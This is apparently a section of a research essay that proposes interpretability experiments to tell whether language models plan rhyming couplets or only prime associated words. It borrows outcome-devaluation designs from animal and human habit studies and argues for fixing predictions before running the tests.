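No one seems to have published this test on couplets. In the closest result, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the active concept "Spanish" with "French", which changed the author that Claude named but not the language in which it continued the passage. The concept's effect depended on the task, as we would expect in the couplet if the model were planning. The middle of a line of verse would be a fairer test than a page of Spanish, because an association could more easily affect the output there.

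### Forcing a detour

A model that is writing toward "rabbit" should be able to reach it even if the wording before it changes. Suppose Claude has written "His hunger was like" and the experimenter adds "an" instead of letting Claude write "a". "Rabbit" can't come next, but Claude could still reach it through an adjective, as in "like an eager rabbit". Or it could write "like an animal", which is good English but leaves no natural place for "rabbit".

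"Animal" is an associate of "rabbit", so if the "rabbit" feature only primes, removing it after the forced "an" should make "animal" less likely. If the model is planning to end the line with "rabbit", the feature should favor adjectives such as "eager", which leave room for "rabbit" to follow, and removing it should make "animal" more likely relative to them. If the model relies on cue retrieval and will look up the rhyme only at the end of the line, removing the feature should make no difference at this point.

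The experimenter would need many such detours, each offering one word that is associated with the target but doesn't lead to it, and another that leads to the target but isn't associated with it. As a control, the experimenter could force an equally surprising word that keeps the original route open. Ending on the same rhyme sound would be weak evidence of planning, because the model still has the first line in its context. A return to the same word would be more informative, but only if it happens more often than when the target feature is removed.

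Jacopin ran part of this experiment by accident, because the opening word that his injection forced on Gemma 2 2B acted as a kind of detour. When he injected the word without suppressing anything, 164 of 720 lines still ended in the poem's own rhyme family, compared with 220 without steering. The count rose in some poems and fell in others. The model could evidently reach the rhyme from an unplanned opening, though cue retrieval would be enough for that. He didn't score whether lines returned to the word they would otherwise have ended on.

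*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports a smaller intervention that forced models to use the wrong article. The better models sometimes still wrote the expected noun. A model that adapted its plan to the wrong article might have written "a qualified accountant" rather than "a accountant", so an experimenter should count the two separately.

Some models may never have learned to recover from a poor choice of word. During ordinary training, a model predicts each word of a text that someone else has written. If it would have chosen a word that made the text hard to continue, it doesn't have to recover, because the text supplies the right word anyway. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggests that this weakens the pressure to plan, and that models trained by reinforcement on their own output may face more pressure. A detour test should therefore compare the two kinds of model, since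 a model trained only on text might fail for lack of practice.

### Making the target unsuitable

Psychologists who study animals have a test for whether an action is aimed at its outcome. *Investigating habits*, a review of this research, describes an early version by Adams. Animals learned to press a lever for a reward. Adams then paired the reward with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and returned the animals to the lever without giving them any reward. Animals without extensive training pressed less. Pressing the lever had never led to anything unpleasant for them, so they must have combined what they knew about the lever with the reward's new value.

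*Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* describes the usual version of outcome devaluation, in which rats learn to press one lever for food pellets and another for sugar solution. They then eat as much as they like of one reward and choose between the levers, with neither reward delivered. They typically press more for the one they haven't just eaten. Balleine, in *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, adds that long practice makes such actions insensitive to the reward's value, so the rat keeps pressing out of habit.

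Balleine pairs devaluation with a test of whether the action still causes the outcome. The experimenter gives free food until the animal is as likely to get it without pressing as with pressing,

$$p(\text{food} \mid \text{press}) = p(\text{food} \mid \text{no press}),$$

and an animal that is sensitive to the connection stops pressing. The "audit" comparison applies the same idea to words, because there "an" makes the outcome no more likely than "a" does. Balleine traces this battery of tests partly to Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action*. That paper doesn't treat association and goals as exclusive alternatives. It attributes part of the influence of hunger and thirst on goal-directed actions to associations between surrounding cues and the reward.

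People can show both kinds of control in the same experiment. *Motivational sensitivity of outcome-response priming* (Watson, Wiers and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments in which the thought of an outcome activates the action that used to produce it. The skeptic makes a very similar claim about "rabbit" and "like". In one experiment, participants learned to press one key for chocolate Smarties and another for popcorn, and separately learned which abstract patterns went with each food. Then they ate one of the foods until they were full. Afterward, they pressed less for that food when no pattern was on the screen, but still pressed for it when its pattern appeared.

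A couplet could be used in much the same way. The model reads the carrot line and the line break, where "rabbit" becomes active. The prompt then adds a note, such as "The last word of the next line must not be an animal", and asks for the second line. This is cleaner than the rat experiments in one respect. Later text can't alter activity the model has already computed, so "rabbit" is exactly as active on the original line break as it would have been without the note. The experimenter removes "rabbit" at that line break and looks at how the early words of the new line change. If "rabbit" still favours "like", it is behaving like the pattern on the screen. If it no longer does, the model's use of the concept depends on whether the ending is still allowed.

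Suppressing the feature can't replace the note, because suppression should change the line under both the priming and planning readings. None of the couplet experiments described so far made a target unsuitable while leaving its feature active.

Adding any note changes the text, so the comparison prompt needs a note of the same length that rules out something irrelevant, such as the names of cities. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports a similar control. Before one test, the mice drank their fill of the flavour they had earned by pressing. Before another, they drank their fill of a different flavour of the same drink. They were equally full both times, but mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had earned.

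The experimenter also has to check that the model has taken in the note. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that several studies of people went wrong at this step. Participants who kept pressing for a food they had supposedly gone off seemed to be acting from habit, but some may still have wanted it. The researchers replaced food with money and made the devalued outcome cost the participant something. Most of the 107 participants then behaved as if they were pursuing a goal. Habit-like pressing was more common among those for whom the devaluation had worked less well, and the researchers found the same connection in two earlier datasets they reanalysed.

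For a language model, the check would be to ask the model on each prompt whether the line may end in "rabbit", and to exclude the prompts it gets wrong. An average over all prompts wouldn't be enough, because a few failures could look like priming.

A positive result would also need careful interpretation. Watson and colleagues list four studies in which cues did lose some of their power after devaluation, and suggest the design of three of them may have encouraged an explicit strategy. People may be able to override an association without losing it. Similarly, a model that stopped writing toward "rabbit" after the note might still have the association and use it elsewhere.

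### The predictions side by side

| Test | What to measure | Priming predicts | Planning predicts | Related results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association against need | effect of "accountant" and "audit" on "an" | both raise it, in either format | "accountant" raises it only when the answer needs it | article test with random features as a control |
| Invented nouns | choice of article when the definitions swap | no change | the article follows the noun | two-step questions about invented facts |
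| Same cue, different task | effect of removing "rabbit" on "like" | the same fall in every task | a fall only when "rabbit" is a suitable ending | "Spanish" replaced with "French" |
| Forced detour | effect of "rabbit" on "animal" after "like an" | more likely | less likely | rhymes after a forced first word |
| Unsuitable target | effect of "rabbit" on "like" after the note | persists | disappears | tests on rats, mice and people |

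The predictions in the second column from the right assume that the model plans whenever it can. A mixture of priming and planning would give intermediate results, so the size of each effect matters as well as its direction. The "animal" detour is perhaps the most informative of the five experiments, because the two readings predict opposite signs for the effect.

### Whether the priming reading can fail

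A skeptic could fit the priming reading to any result of these experiments by choosing the associations and their strengths afterwards. If "accountant" favours "a" when the answer is a full title, perhaps it primed "certified", which goes with "a". If "audit" has no effect, perhaps it is associated with "an" only in sentences about audits. If a ban on animals stops "rabbit" from favouring "like", perhaps attention read the feature less strongly. Each explanation is possible, but if the skeptic can choose them after seeing the results, the priming reading predicts nothing.

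Many papers on habits have treated a habit as an action that is insensitive to its consequences, and *Hierarchical Action Control* warns that habits are not straightforward to demonstrate. If any action that fails a test for goal-directedness counts as a habit, a badly run test will make many actions look like habits when they aren't, which Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspect has happened. Defining priming as whatever fails a test for planning would create the same problem. The skeptic has to predict a specific effect, for instance that "audit" will raise the probability of "an" as much as "accountant" does.

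That means settling the terms of the priming rule before the experiment. The associations $s(w,r)$ should come from ordinary text in which no ending is due, and then stay fixed. The strength $a$ may vary with the position in the line, but the skeptic has to say how, and can't let it depend on whether a word helps to reach the ending. If the explanation relies on a middle term such as "certified", the skeptic should name it in advance. A feature for that term should be active, and removing the feature should weaken the effect. The skeptic also has to set a limit on how far the results may depart from these predictions. In the example with 30 nouns, the limit might be an average $C$ of 2.

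The defender of planning also has to accept limits on how to interpret the results. A line that ends in "a timid hare" can't count as a success for the target "rabbit" unless the experimenter decided beforehand that the target was a kind of animal. The defender also can't explain every failure by saying that the model had a different plan.

Writing the criteria down early doesn't guarantee that they are good. Jacopin registered his before running the experiment on whole lines, but the registered count included lines that merely repeated the injected word. He kept that count, added five others labelled exploratory, and let readers compare them. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had predicted that their participants would form a single goal-directed group. They found two groups, said the prediction had failed, and argued that the result still supported their view because the habit-like group was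 small. Readers can judge that argument because the original prediction is on record.

The priming reading of couplets could also fail if the skeptic made similar commitments. Suppose the "rabbit" feature makes "animal" more likely in ordinary prose, and the skeptic accepts this effect as the measure of the two words' association. If the same feature, at the same strength, makes "animal" less likely after "His hunger was like an" and favours adjectives that "rabbit" can follow, a fixed association between the two words can't explain both results.
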